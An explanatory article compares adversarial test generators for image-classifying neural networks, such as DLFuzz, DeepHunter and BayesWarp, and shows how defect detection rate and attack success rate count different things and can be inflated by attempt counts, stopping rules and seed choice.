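# Defect detection rate and attack success rate as measures for comparing generators of adversarial tests

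## How test generators for neural networks work

A test input generator is a program that creates inputs intended to make a neural network fail. Most research on these programs concerns image classifiers, networks that give each picture one label, such as "school bus" or the digit 9, from a fixed list. A typical generator starts from seeds, which are pictures whose correct labels are already known. It makes altered copies of them and checks whether the network still returns the right label. Researchers often compare generators by defect detection rate and attack success rate, which both measure how often a generator makes the network fail. The result depends on whether one counts seeds or generated inputs, since one seed can produce many inputs.

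### Testing without a specification

Ordinary software testing compares a program's output with a specification, a written description of what the program should do. A neural network has no specification of this kind because nobody wrote its rules. Training adjusts thousands or millions of numerical weights until the network mostly gives the right answers on example data, and according to *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), even the developers mostly do not know what rules the network has learned. Running all of the code also does not ensure that a test covers the learned behaviour. For most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested, a single randomly picked input executed 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons, the small computing units that hold the learned behaviour.

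*Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that the possible inputs to a network are practically infinite in number, so a tester cannot list them all with their correct outputs. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) notes that a network does not crash on senseless input but assigns a label to anything of the right size and format. A tester therefore needs an oracle, a rule that decides whether an output counts as a failure. People could serve as the oracle by labelling every new picture, but a generator can produce thousands of pictures, which makes this slow and expensive.

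Test generators usually assume that a slightly changed input keeps the label of the original. For example, a generator slightly changes a picture that people have labelled as a 9 and assumes that the result is still a 9. If the network now returns 4, the generator records a failure. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the common answer to the oracle problem, the difficulty of knowing the correct output for a new input. The validity of a recorded failure depends on the assumption, which researchers call label preservation. If the change is large enough to turn the 9 into a real 4, the network's answer is correct and the generator is wrong to record a failure.

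Some tools need no human labels. DeepXplore gives the same picture to several networks trained for the same task and checks whether their answers differ. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) lists two drawbacks of this method: it requires running several systems, and it misses any error that all of them share. *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) uses a single network and compares its answer on the altered picture with its answer on the original. This takes little computation, but a mismatch proves only that one of the two answers is wrong, and that may be the answer on the original. Duan and colleagues use the same rule in part of their work, but they treat a changed answer as a sign of unstable decisions, not as a definite error.

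### One pass of the loop

DLFuzz is a good example because its loop is short. The seed is a handwritten 9 from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 digit images, each 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. The network classifies the seed correctly.

1. The tool works out how to alter the seed. It computes a gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction in which a slight change would raise a chosen score. In DLFuzz the score goes up when the network becomes less confident in "9", when it becomes more confident in the four runner-up labels, and when certain little-tested or otherwise interesting neurons become more active. (That last part rests on neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests have activated, used here as a guide for the search.)
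2. It adds a small change in that direction to the picture.
3. It queries the network with the altered picture.
4. It compares the new answer with the old one. If the network returns 4, the tool saves the picture as a failure. If the answer is still 9, the tool alters the picture again, until it reaches its limit of attempts.

Guo and colleagues show an image of a 9 that the network classified as a 4 after a change too faint to see. They also inspected all 366 failures that their tool had produced and found none in which the object itself had changed. This supports giving the changed image the same label as the original, though only for very small changes, and the researchers were checking their own tool's output.

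The limit in step 4 is part of the search budget, which is the number of mutations, queries or seconds that a generator may use on each seed. The number of failures also depends on what the generator does after a success. DLFuzz reuses promising intermediate pictures as new starting points, so one seed can lead to several failures. On one of the digit networks, 20 seeds led to 47 failures, whereas a tool that stops at the first failure for each seed could have reported at most 20.

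The loop comes from fuzzing, an older technique in which a program feeds many mutated inputs to other software and checks whether it crashes. A wrong output from a neural network doesn't cause a crash, so the neural version needs an oracle to detect failures and some way of keeping the changes small.

### How large is a change?

"Small" needs a measure. The size of the difference between a seed and the input made from it is the perturbation magnitude, and researchers usually compute it with one of three norms, which Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, define along these lines:

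- The L0 norm is the number of values that changed.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change: square each pixel's change, add up the squares and take the square root.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value.

Different measures of the size of a change can rank the same two changes differently. For example, suppose an image has four pixels, each with brightness 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Change A brightens only one pixel by 0.4, and change B brightens all four by 0.3. Change A is larger when measured by the largest change to any single pixel, but smaller when measured by the total change across all pixels.

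| | New pixel values | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Change B | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

B is a larger change than A by L0 and L2 but a smaller one by L-infinity. The gap between the L2 and L-infinity magnitudes grows with the number of pixels changed. On an MNIST digit, changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an L-infinity magnitude of 0.25 and an L2 magnitude of 7. So a claim that one generator makes smaller changes than another is hard to interpret without knowing the norm.

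A generator's perturbation budget, which papers write as the Greek letter epsilon, is the largest magnitude it may use. The budget is a proxy for whether a person would still give the picture the same label, which nobody can compute. Huang and colleagues say that a distance should ideally match human perception, but none of the three norms does so reliably. For example, a 9 rotated by a few degrees is plainly still a 9, although many pixels have changed.

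### Altering pixels or synthesising images

Generators fall into two broad families. The older one directly changes the pixels of a seed image. DeepXplore, an example of this family, changes an image along the gradient until several networks give different outputs for it, while also trying to activate neurons that earlier tests did not. In one case it found, a self-driving network steered left on a photograph of a road but right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. DLFuzz does something similar with a single network.

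*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) is closer to classic fuzzing. It chooses at random among eight everyday transformations (contrast, brightness, blur, noise, shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation) and keeps the altered images that raise coverage. It combines two norms to limit the size of pixel changes. No pixel may change by more than a set bound, unless only a few pixels have changed, in which case they may change by any amount. It allows one geometric transformation per image, and after a rotation it measures further pixel changes against the rotated copy, because the pixels no longer line up with those of the seed.

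*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) adapts a debugging method that ranks lines of code by how often they run in failed tests, and uses it to rank neurons. A neuron counts as suspicious if it is active mostly when the network makes mistakes. The tool then alters correctly classified pictures to activate the suspicious neurons more strongly, keeping the changes within an L-infinity limit.

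The other family uses a generative model, a network that has learned to produce pictures resembling its training data. Most 28 by 28 grids of grey values look like static, so an unrestricted search through them will find failures on images that no camera or pen would produce. To avoid such images, *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and the other turns such a list back into a picture. SINVAD alters the list, and the resulting picture tends to look like a digit whatever the alteration. To check this, Kang and colleagues ran the same simple search twice with the same target, once on raw pixels and once on the compressed lists. Both runs scored about equally well. The researchers then compared the images by eye, which is arguably the only way to judge them. The raw-pixel image had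 no overall structure, while the other looked like a handwritten digit.

AdvGAN, presented in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018), falls between the families. Surveys usually class it with the generative models, and it does train one, but that model outputs a perturbation, which the tool then adds to a seed. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish altered pictures from real ones, which pushes the first network towards realistic results. A penalty discourages perturbations whose L2 norm exceeds a chosen bound. Training takes time, but afterwards AdvGAN needs only one pass per seed and no search.

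Recent work has moved towards synthesis. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, write that the most advanced generators now rely on generative AI. They add that variational autoencoders produce poor images, conventional generative adversarial networks (the kind behind AdvGAN) mix up features that a tester would like to vary separately, and diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, need a lot of computing. Synthesis can also remove the need for a labelled seed. The tool of Chen and colleagues starts from a randomly generated face or object instead of a labelled photograph and uses a separate vision-language model to label the final tests, so the oracle is only as reliable as that model. Other synthesising tools still use seeds. LATTE, the generator of Duan and colleagues, compresses a real picture and shifts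 it part of the way towards a picture of another class.

### Testers and attackers

Software engineers built most of these test generators. Security researchers had started making networks fail some years earlier, using methods they call attacks to produce inputs they call adversarial examples.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step. If L is the network's loss, a number that grows as its answer gets worse, the attack computes

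x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

which moves every pixel of the seed x by the full budget ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues tried misclassified 89.4% of the results. FGSM makes no attempt to find the smallest change that works; as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains, its purpose is speed.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region around the seed, PGD moves the picture back to the nearest point inside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, defined its aim as finding the change with the highest loss among all changes in an allowed set. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation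 Models* (2025).

PGD can still fail when the user sets its step size badly, and a failed attack makes a weak network look strong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to address this problem. AutoAttack combines two self-adjusting versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds, and the user doesn't have to tune any of them. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the models' makers had reported, often by more than 10%.

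Security researchers want to know the worst case within a stated threat. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask anyone who proposes a defence to first set out a threat model that states the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge of the network, and the changes the attacker may make. For images, the allowed changes are usually defined by a norm and an epsilon. They also explain why random testing is not enough. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have a chance of just under 0.1% of finding the failure, whereas an adversary searches for it deliberately. For this purpose, one success per seed is enough, because a second way to make the network misread the same 9 adds nothing to the finding that it was possible within the budget.

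Software testers look for failures with different causes so that they can repair a range of weaknesses, often by adding the failures to the training data. Pei and colleagues improved a network's accuracy by up to 3% this way. They also warned that a tool that only looks for disagreements between networks might keep finding the same underlying fault in different forms. Duan and colleagues make a similar distinction, writing that attacks usually maximise success under an explicit limit on the change to the input, while testing also considers how varied the failures are.

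In practice, software testing tools and adversarial attacks overlap, since DLFuzz and DeepFault both use gradients much as FGSM does. But each field introduced its own measure. Xiao and colleagues reported an attack success rate for AdvGAN and compared it with other attacks under the same L-infinity limit, 0.3 on MNIST. Mzoughi and colleagues took the defect detection rate from the DeepHunter work and applied both rates to four tools, three built for software testing and one, AdvGAN, built as an attack.

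## How the two rates are defined

Mzoughi and colleagues define the two rates as fractions that count different things:

- Defect detection rate (DDR) = seeds with at least one failure / all seeds
- Attack success rate (ASR) = generated inputs that are failures / all generated inputs

If a tool makes 30 altered copies of one seed picture and two of them fool the network, the DDR counts that seed once, as it would if all 30 had. The same seed adds 2 to the numerator of the ASR and 30 to the denominator. Mzoughi and colleagues use the DDR to judge how thoroughly a generator covers the test set, and the ASR to judge how often its outputs fool the network.

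### Counting one run in two ways

Some notation makes the difference easier to study. A generator starts from n seeds. From seed number i it produces kᵢ outputs, of which sᵢ are failures, so sᵢ lies somewhere between 0 and kᵢ. Then

DDR = (number of seeds with sᵢ ≥ 1) / n

ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ)

The DDR depends only on whether sᵢ is zero for each seed. The ASR also depends on the size of sᵢ and on kᵢ, the number of outputs from the seed. It is the average of the seeds' success rates, sᵢ/kᵢ, weighted by kᵢ, so a seed with 50 outputs has 50 times the weight of a seed with one.

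An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Generators A and B use the same ten seeds, and each produces five images per seed, or 50 in total. The table gives the number of failures for each seed.

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Generator B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |

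Generator A found a failure for eight of the ten seeds, so its DDR is 80%. Only 9 of its 50 images were failures, so its ASR is 18%. Generator B, which also produced 50 images, has a lower DDR (40%) but a higher ASR (38%). The two rates therefore rank the generators in opposite order, and both rankings are correct.

### How far apart the rates can be

The two rates are not independent. Every seed that counts towards the DDR has at least one failure, so the number of such seeds cannot be larger than the total number of failures. Dividing both by n gives

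DDR ≤ ASR × (mean number of outputs per seed)

Generator A has an ASR of 18% and produces five outputs per seed, so its DDR can be at most 90%. Its DDR is 80% because two of the failures came from seed 3.

This inequality is useful when a paper reports both rates but not the number of generated inputs. For example, Mzoughi and colleagues report a DDR of 72.04% and an ASR of 5.97% for DeepHunter on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The DDR is about 12 times the ASR, so in some runs DeepHunter must have produced at least 12 images per seed on average.

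A second inequality holds if every seed gets the same number of outputs, k. Seeds without a failure add nothing to the total number of failures, and each of the others adds at most k. The total is therefore at most k times the number of seeds with a failure. Dividing by the total number of outputs, which is n × k, shows that the ASR cannot exceed the DDR. Together with the first inequality this gives

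ASR ≤ DDR ≤ k × ASR

Generator B's attack success rate of 40% is close to the lower limit of 38% because nearly every image it made from its four productive seeds was a failure. Generator A is close to the upper limit because each of its productive seeds gave few failures. If k is 1, the two limits coincide and the rates are equal. AdvGAN and DeepFault make one altered image per seed, and Mzoughi and colleagues report the same value for both rates whenever they test either tool.

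An ASR above the DDR therefore shows that the generator did not treat all seeds alike. Suppose generator B now abandons a seed if the first image does not fool the network, and that the first image did fool it for seeds 1 to 4. Those four seeds still produce five images each, but the other six now produce only one each. The total falls from 50 images to 26, of which 19 are the same failures as before. The ASR rises from 38% to 73% only because B no longer produces 24 images that were not failures, and the DDR stays at 40%.

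However a generator divides its effort, its ASR cannot exceed the share of outputs that came from seeds with at least one failure, because all failures come from those seeds. In the changed version of B, that share is 20 out of 26, or 77%. Mzoughi and colleagues report an ASR of 80.2% and a DDR of 52.3% for SINVAD on CIFAR-10. If both figures follow the printed formulas, at least 80.2% of SINVAD's images came from the 52.3% of seeds for which it found a failure. Those seeds then produced, on average, at least about 3.7 times as many images per seed as the rest.

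### One name, several fractions

Other papers use the names DDR and ASR for other fractions, and some use other names for the fractions above. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, use the two names interchangeably and define both as

1 − accuracy on the perturbed inputs

This merger matters little in their experiments, because each test suite contains 100 images and the attack turns each image into one perturbed image. Since k is 1, counting seeds gives the same result as counting outputs. The definition becomes ambiguous for a tool like DeepHunter, which can produce many images from one seed. In that case, "accuracy on the perturbed inputs" gives the ASR, whatever the author calls it.

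Harel-Canada and colleagues also test networks that steer a car. These networks output an angle instead of a label, so accuracy in the usual sense does not apply. The researchers divide the range of angles into 25 two-degree intervals and treat each interval as a label. An output that is off by one degree can fall in the neighbouring interval, and it then counts as an error just as steering off the road does.

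In *Efficient Adversarial Input Generation via Neural Net Patching*, Khan, Madhukar and Sharma (2022) present AIGENT, a tool that first looks for a small change to the network's weights that would change its answer, and then for a change to the image that has the same effect. They define "defect detection" as the number of images successfully attacked divided by the total number of images. In one experiment, AIGENT succeeded on 9,140 of 10,000 MNIST digits, or 91.4%. Defect detection in this sense is the share of seeds with a failure, which Mzoughi and colleagues call the DDR. But Khan and colleagues credit the criterion to Harel-Canada and colleagues, who had defined it in terms of accuracy.

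*DeepSearch* (Zhang, Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) uses the name ASR for the DDR, defining it as the percentage of input images (seeds) for which its attack finds an adversarial example. The attack has access only to the network's scores for each label, so it searches by trying one altered image after another. The rate does not count these trial images, and the paper reports the number of queries separately.

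The two definitions give very different results in practice. DeepSearch succeeded on all 1,000 seeds against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, using an average of 247 queries per seed. Its ASR is 100% by Zhang and colleagues' definition. It would be about 0.4% by Mzoughi and colleagues' definition if every image sent to the network counted as a generated input and only the last one for each seed were a failure.

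Duan, Che and Yang (2026) use a more descriptive name for the DDR in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, which presents a generator called BayesWarp. Their "failure-inducing seed rate" is the fraction of seeds for which the tool produces at least one failure. They also report the number of failures, and they allow every tool 10,000 mutations per seed. If each tool uses its whole allowance and every mutation counts as a generated input, the number of failures is the ASR multiplied by a constant, so the two rank the tools in the same order. The BayesWarp evaluation may therefore contain something very close to an ASR, even though Duan and colleagues write that researchers do not judge testing tools by that rate.

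"Fooling rate" is another common name. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulate an attack on networks that recognise military vehicles in radar images, in which the attacker places metal reflectors on and around a vehicle. They define

fooling rate = (inputs classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it) / (inputs classified correctly before the attack)

They calculate the rate separately for each type of vehicle and then average the results, so a type with few images counts as much as a type with many. Lemeire and colleagues treat "fooling rate" and "attack success rate" as later names for what Goodfellow and colleagues had called the error rate. However, their formula leaves out inputs that the network got wrong before any attack, which an ordinary error rate would include.

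The table sets the definitions side by side.

| Name | Used by | Numerator | Denominator | Leaves out seeds already misclassified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection rate | Mzoughi and colleagues | Seeds with at least one failure | All seeds | Yes, when choosing seeds |
| Attack success rate | Mzoughi and colleagues | Generated inputs that are failures | All generated inputs | Yes, when choosing seeds |
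| Defect detection rate or attack success rate | Harel-Canada and colleagues | Misclassified perturbed inputs | All perturbed inputs | Not stated |
| Defect detection | Khan and colleagues | Images successfully attacked | All images | Not stated |
| Success rate, written ASR | Zhang and colleagues | Seeds with an adversarial example | All seeds | Yes, when choosing seeds |
| Failure-inducing seed rate | Duan and colleagues, for BayesWarp | Seeds with at least one failure | All seeds | Yes, when choosing seeds |
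| Fooling rate | Lemeire and colleagues | Inputs right before the attack and wrong after it | Inputs right before the attack | Yes, in the formula |

### Seeds that the network already gets wrong

Almost every network misclassifies some pictures even before a generator changes them. If the seeds include such pictures, some definitions count those errors toward the generator's rate. For example, if a network classifies 90% of the seeds correctly and a generator returns every picture unchanged, accuracy on the returned pictures is still 90%. A defect detection rate defined as 1 minus that accuracy is then 10%, even though the generator changed nothing.

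Doing nothing scores higher with less accurate networks. The evaluations of DeepFault and BayesWarp avoid this problem because both start only from pictures that the network classifies correctly. Eniser and colleagues evaluated DeepFault on three CIFAR-10 networks with accuracies between 70.1% and 76.1%, for which doing nothing would otherwise score between 24% and 30%. The BayesWarp evaluation includes two networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Their accuracies are about 74% and 76%, so doing nothing would otherwise score around 25%.

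The size of the error is easy to work out. Let a be the network's accuracy on the unaltered seeds and f the fooling rate, and suppose the generator makes one output per seed and never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Then

1 − accuracy on the perturbed inputs = (1 − a) + a × f

The first term is the free score. For example, suppose there are 100 seeds, the network is right on 90 of them, and the generator changes 45 of those 90 to a wrong answer. Three reasonable-looking calculations give three results:

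- 45 new errors out of the 90 seeds that were right at first: 50%
- 55 errors in total out of 100 seeds: 55%
- 45 new errors out of 100 seeds: 45%

The first is the fooling rate, and the second is 1 minus the accuracy on the perturbed inputs. The third is a possible reading of Khan and colleagues' formula, "images successfully attacked divided by all images". On that reading, no generator could score more than 90% here. Their experiment used 10,000 MNIST images, the size of the standard MNIST test set. If they used that whole set, it very likely included some digits that their network already misclassified, and it is unclear from their formula how they counted those.

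The free score helps weak generators most and makes the differences between generators look smaller. On a network with 70% accuracy, generators with fooling rates of 20% and 40% would score 44% and 58%. The second fools the network twice as often but scores only about a third higher. Their order stays the same as long as both are tested on the same network with the same seeds, but the order is unreliable when the scores come from different papers. A generator that leaves the seeds unchanged scores 30% on the network with 70% accuracy, while one with a fooling rate of 20% scores only 24% on a network with 95% accuracy.

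Alterations can also correct mistakes. Brightening a dark photograph, for example, might help the network recognise it, which would raise the accuracy on the perturbed inputs. If r is the share of wrong answers that become right, the free score falls from (1 − a) to (1 − a) × (1 − r). Such corrections are presumably rare with attacks like PGD, which push every picture away from its correct label. They could be more common with the random everyday transformations that DeepHunter uses.

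BayesWarp, like DLFuzz, counts a failure when the network's answer to the modified input differs from its answer to the original seed. A generator that changes nothing therefore scores zero, but a change that corrects the network's mistake counts as a failure. Starting only from correctly classified seeds avoids this problem, because the network's first answer is then the correct label. It also avoids giving credit for seeds the network already misclassified. Mzoughi and colleagues drew ten groups of 100 such seeds from each dataset, Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 per dataset, and Duan and colleagues used 100.

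Choosing seeds this way creates a smaller problem for comparing networks. Different networks misclassify different pictures, so each would have its own set of seeds. To avoid this when comparing versions of the same network saved at three stages of training, Xie and colleagues used only seeds that all three versions classified correctly.

### Where the name "defect detection rate" came from

"Defect detection" is a common term in software testing, where a defect is a fault in the program. Harel-Canada and colleagues refer to an older debate about whether tests that run more of a program's code also find more of its defects. It is less clear who first defined a defect detection rate for neural networks.

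Mzoughi and colleagues credit the DDR to the papers on DeepFault and DeepHunter. In one place, they mistakenly cite an unrelated program also called DeepHunter, a 2021 tool for finding cyber threats. Elsewhere they cite the correct DeepHunter paper, in the version published at a software testing conference in 2019.

In their evaluation of DeepFault, Eniser and colleagues report the network's accuracy and loss on the altered images and do not define a defect detection rate. With one setting of the tool, accuracy on a digit network fell to 16%, compared with 59% when the tool picked its target neurons at random. The researchers do not convert these figures into detection or success rates, but a reader can. Every seed was correctly classified and produced one image, so the defect detection rate and the attack success rate are both 84% with that setting and 41% with random selection.

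In the 2018 DeepHunter paper, Xie and colleagues report the number of failures in their experiments rather than a rate. One setting produced about 8,600 distinct failures from 1,000 seeds on a small digit network. That averages about 8.6 failures per seed, but the DDR could be anywhere from a few percent to 100%, depending on how the failures were spread over the seeds. The 2019 conference version may have added a rate.

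Early papers also used the word "defect" for a single input. *DeepEvolution* (2019) deals with quantization, the storage of a network's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on smaller devices. It lists the "number of quantization defects" that each method found, meaning the number of inputs on which the original network and the reduced one disagree. An older tool, TensorFuzz, found 8 such inputs in one setting and 17 in another. These counts have no denominator, and several of the inputs might have the same cause.

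The paper by Harel-Canada and colleagues is the earliest of these to give a formula for a "defect detection rate", and it uses the formula based on accuracy. The share of seeds with a failure may have a separate history. Duan and colleagues credit their failure-inducing seed rate to earlier testing tools, including ADAPT. If that is right, testers were already using, under another name, the fraction that Mzoughi and colleagues call the DDR.

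Mzoughi and colleagues credit the attack success rate to a 2021 paper by Wu and colleagues on discrepancies in how researchers evaluate attacks, but the name already appears in the 2018 AdvGAN paper.

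## What the rates reward: number of attempts, choice of seeds and denominators

Both rates depend on how many inputs a generator makes from each seed, when it stops, and which seeds it starts from. So two research groups could run the same generator on the same network, with the same limit on the size of changes, and still publish very different rates.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each altered copy of a seed has a chance p of fooling the network, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one does not affect the chances of the next. The network then gets all n copies right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives

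chance of at least one failure in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is the same for every seed, this is also the expected DDR. The table uses p = 0.05.

| Attempts per seed | Expected DDR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5% |

The generator is equally good in all three rows. Its DDR rises from 5% to almost 100% only because it makes more attempts, while its ASR stays at 5% because the denominator also counts every extra attempt.

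Real attempts are not independent in this way, partly because some seeds are more fragile than others. Suppose half the seeds have a 10% chance of failing at each attempt and the other half never fail. The average chance is still 5%, but the DDR is now 44% after 20 attempts and can never exceed 50%. For the same average chance and more than one attempt, the expected DDR is highest when all seeds are equally fragile, because further attempts on a seed that has already failed do not raise the DDR.

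Attempts on the same seed are also not independent. Many generators alter their previous picture instead of returning to the seed. A guided search can get closer to a failure with every step, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Once it has found a failure, another small change will often leave the network's answer wrong, so failures tend to come in long runs. A tool that has no random element and restarts from the same seed makes the same picture every time, so 100 attempts produce only one distinct test.

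The formula is still useful as a rough check. On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter had a DDR of 72% and an ASR of 6%, which is about what the formula gives for 21 attempts per seed. So a high DDR with a low ASR may only mean that the tool made many attempts.

### When to stop and what to count

If every attempt on every seed had the same 5% chance of producing a failure, 5% of a generator's outputs would be failures in the long run under any stopping rule. Stopping rules change the ASR because seeds differ and because some attempts build on others. The next table applies five stopping rules to the same generator, using the invented seeds from earlier, half of which have a 10% chance of producing a failure per attempt and half of which never produce one.

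| Rule for each seed | Mean outputs per seed | DDR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 20 attempts | 20 | 44% | 5% |
| Make 100 attempts | 100 | 50% | 5% |
| Stop at the first failure, or after 20 attempts | 14.4 | 44% | 3.1% |
| Give up if the first 5 attempts all miss, otherwise make 20 | 8.1 | 20% | 6.9% |
| Make 20 attempts but save only the failures | 1 | 44% | 100% |

Stopping work on a seed at its first failure saves more than a quarter of the work without lowering the DDR, but the ASR falls from 5% to 3.1% because the tool makes fewer attempts on seeds that fail easily and still makes every allowed attempt on seeds that never fail. Giving up early on seeds that are hard to break raises the ASR, as it did for generator B, but here it also more than halves the number of seeds for which the tool finds a failure. A generator can raise its ASR further by finding one failure and using its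 remaining attempts on slight variations of that image.

The last row concerns which results a tool saves. Some tools, including DLFuzz, save only the images that fooled the network, so an ASR calculated from the saved files will be 100%, however many attempts the tool needed.

A raw count of failures is even easier to inflate because it has no denominator. With 100 of the invented seeds, the generator finds about 44 failures if it makes up to 20 attempts per seed and stops at the first failure, 100 if it always makes all 20 attempts, and 500 if it always makes 100. The count grows more than elevenfold, while the DDR rises only from 44% to 50%.

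### Which seeds

If a researcher used only the fragile half of the invented seeds, 20 attempts per seed would give a DDR of 88% and an ASR of 10%, about twice the rates for the full set. Seeds aren't labelled as fragile in advance, but some ways of choosing them have a similar effect. An attack can probably change a picture's label more easily when the network classifies the original with low confidence. Pictures that the network has already misclassified under another attack are an even more selective sample.

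Chance also affects the measured rates when there are few seeds. If a generator's true DDR is 50%, its measured DDR on a random sample of 100 seeds has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Two equally good generators tested on separate samples of this size would differ by ten points or more about one time in six. Testing both on the same seeds removes much of this noise, because both start from the same easy and hard pictures.

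### BayesWarp and the fixed search budget

The BayesWarp evaluation, published in June 2026, is a good example of current practice. Duan and colleagues gave every tool the same 100 correctly classified seeds per dataset and 10,000 mutations per seed, repeated each experiment five times, and reported the means. The seeds were images the networks had been trained on, and mutating new images might cause misclassification more easily.

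BayesWarp first marks the regions of a picture that most influence the network's answer, and it changes only those. It then picks a target label, starting with the network's second choice, and tries to increase this score:

f = λ × (confidence in the target label) − (1 − λ) × (confidence in the original label)

The weight λ is the target's confidence divided by the sum of the two confidences. At first λ is small, so the search mainly aims to lower the network's confidence in its original answer. As the target's confidence rises, λ grows and the search concentrates on the target. BayesWarp chooses each change by Bayesian optimisation. It draws 32 candidates, estimates their scores with a statistical model of the earlier results, and prefers those whose estimates are high or very uncertain. After a failure it continues with the same target until that target's share of the budget runs out, then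 returns to the seed and tries the next label.

The comparison tools were ADAPT, NSGen and SUNTest, which all use neuron activity to guide the search. The table covers one network per dataset and, for BayesWarp, only the variant that finds its regions with SmoothGrad. Failure counts are rounded to the nearest ten.

| Network and dataset | Tool | Failures | Seeds with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
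| LeNet-5, MNIST | ADAPT | 1,540 | 24% |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | BayesWarp | 3,830 | 49% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | SUNTest | 1,980 | 59% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | NSGen | 4,090 | 100% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | BayesWarp | 5,260 | 100% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | ADAPT | 2,840 | 83% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | NSGen | 4,390 | 100% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | BayesWarp | 5,600 | 100% |

SUNTest also ran on LeNet-5 and found about 1,650 failures. No comparison tool ran on all three datasets. Some of the tools depend on rules tuned to particular networks, and when Duan and colleagues could not transfer a tool cleanly, they call its results reference comparisons.

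On the two colour datasets, the share of seeds with a failure is 100% for both BayesWarp and NSGen, so it cannot rank them. With 10,000 independent attempts, even a seed with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure per attempt would almost certainly fail at least once. The ranking therefore depends on the number of failures, which keeps growing after a seed's first failure. On LeNet-5, the two measures rank BayesWarp's variants differently. The variant that finds regions with Grad-CAM produced 2,552 failures from 34% of the seeds, while the Integrated Gradients variant produced 3,656 from 33%.

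The results also show that real attempts are far from independent. ADAPT found failures for 24 of the 100 seeds on LeNet-5. If all million attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, a DDR of 24% would correspond to only about 27 failures in total. ADAPT found at least 1,540, so its failures were heavily concentrated in a few seeds.

An ASR is harder to work out from these counts because it is unclear whether they are totals or averages per seed. If the ResNet50 count is a total across all 100 seeds, about 0.6% of BayesWarp's million mutations were failures, but if it is an average per seed, the share is 56%. Duan and colleagues define the count as a total. However, the mean of five whole-number totals can only end in .0, .2, .4, .6 or .8, and several published means, such as 3,828.9 for BayesWarp on LeNet-5, do not. An average per seed does not fit every result either. If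 only 33% of seeds had any failures, 10,000 mutations per seed could average at most about 3,300 failures, which is below the 3,656 given for Integrated Gradients.

The fixed budget prevents a tool from scoring higher simply by making more mutations per seed. It does not equalise computing time, since a mutation can take longer in one tool than in another. On ResNet50, NSGen needed 1.87 seconds per failure and the SmoothGrad variant of BayesWarp needed 1.97. With equal time instead of equal mutations, NSGen might have slightly outperformed that variant on that model.

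Duan and colleagues did not equalise perturbation magnitude across the four tools, which shared no limit in any norm. BayesWarp may alter at most 60% of a picture and must keep pixel values close to their normal range. After the tests, the researchers measured how similar each failure was to its seed using CLIP, a network that represents a picture's content as a list of numbers. Identical pictures score 1, and 71.3% of BayesWarp's failures scored at least 0.8, compared with 57.7% for NSGen, 38.1% for SUNTest and 32.4% for ADAPT. This makes it less likely that BayesWarp found more failures just by making larger changes. But similarity of content is not perturbation magnitude, and a check made after the tests cannot show how the other tools would have done under a common limit.

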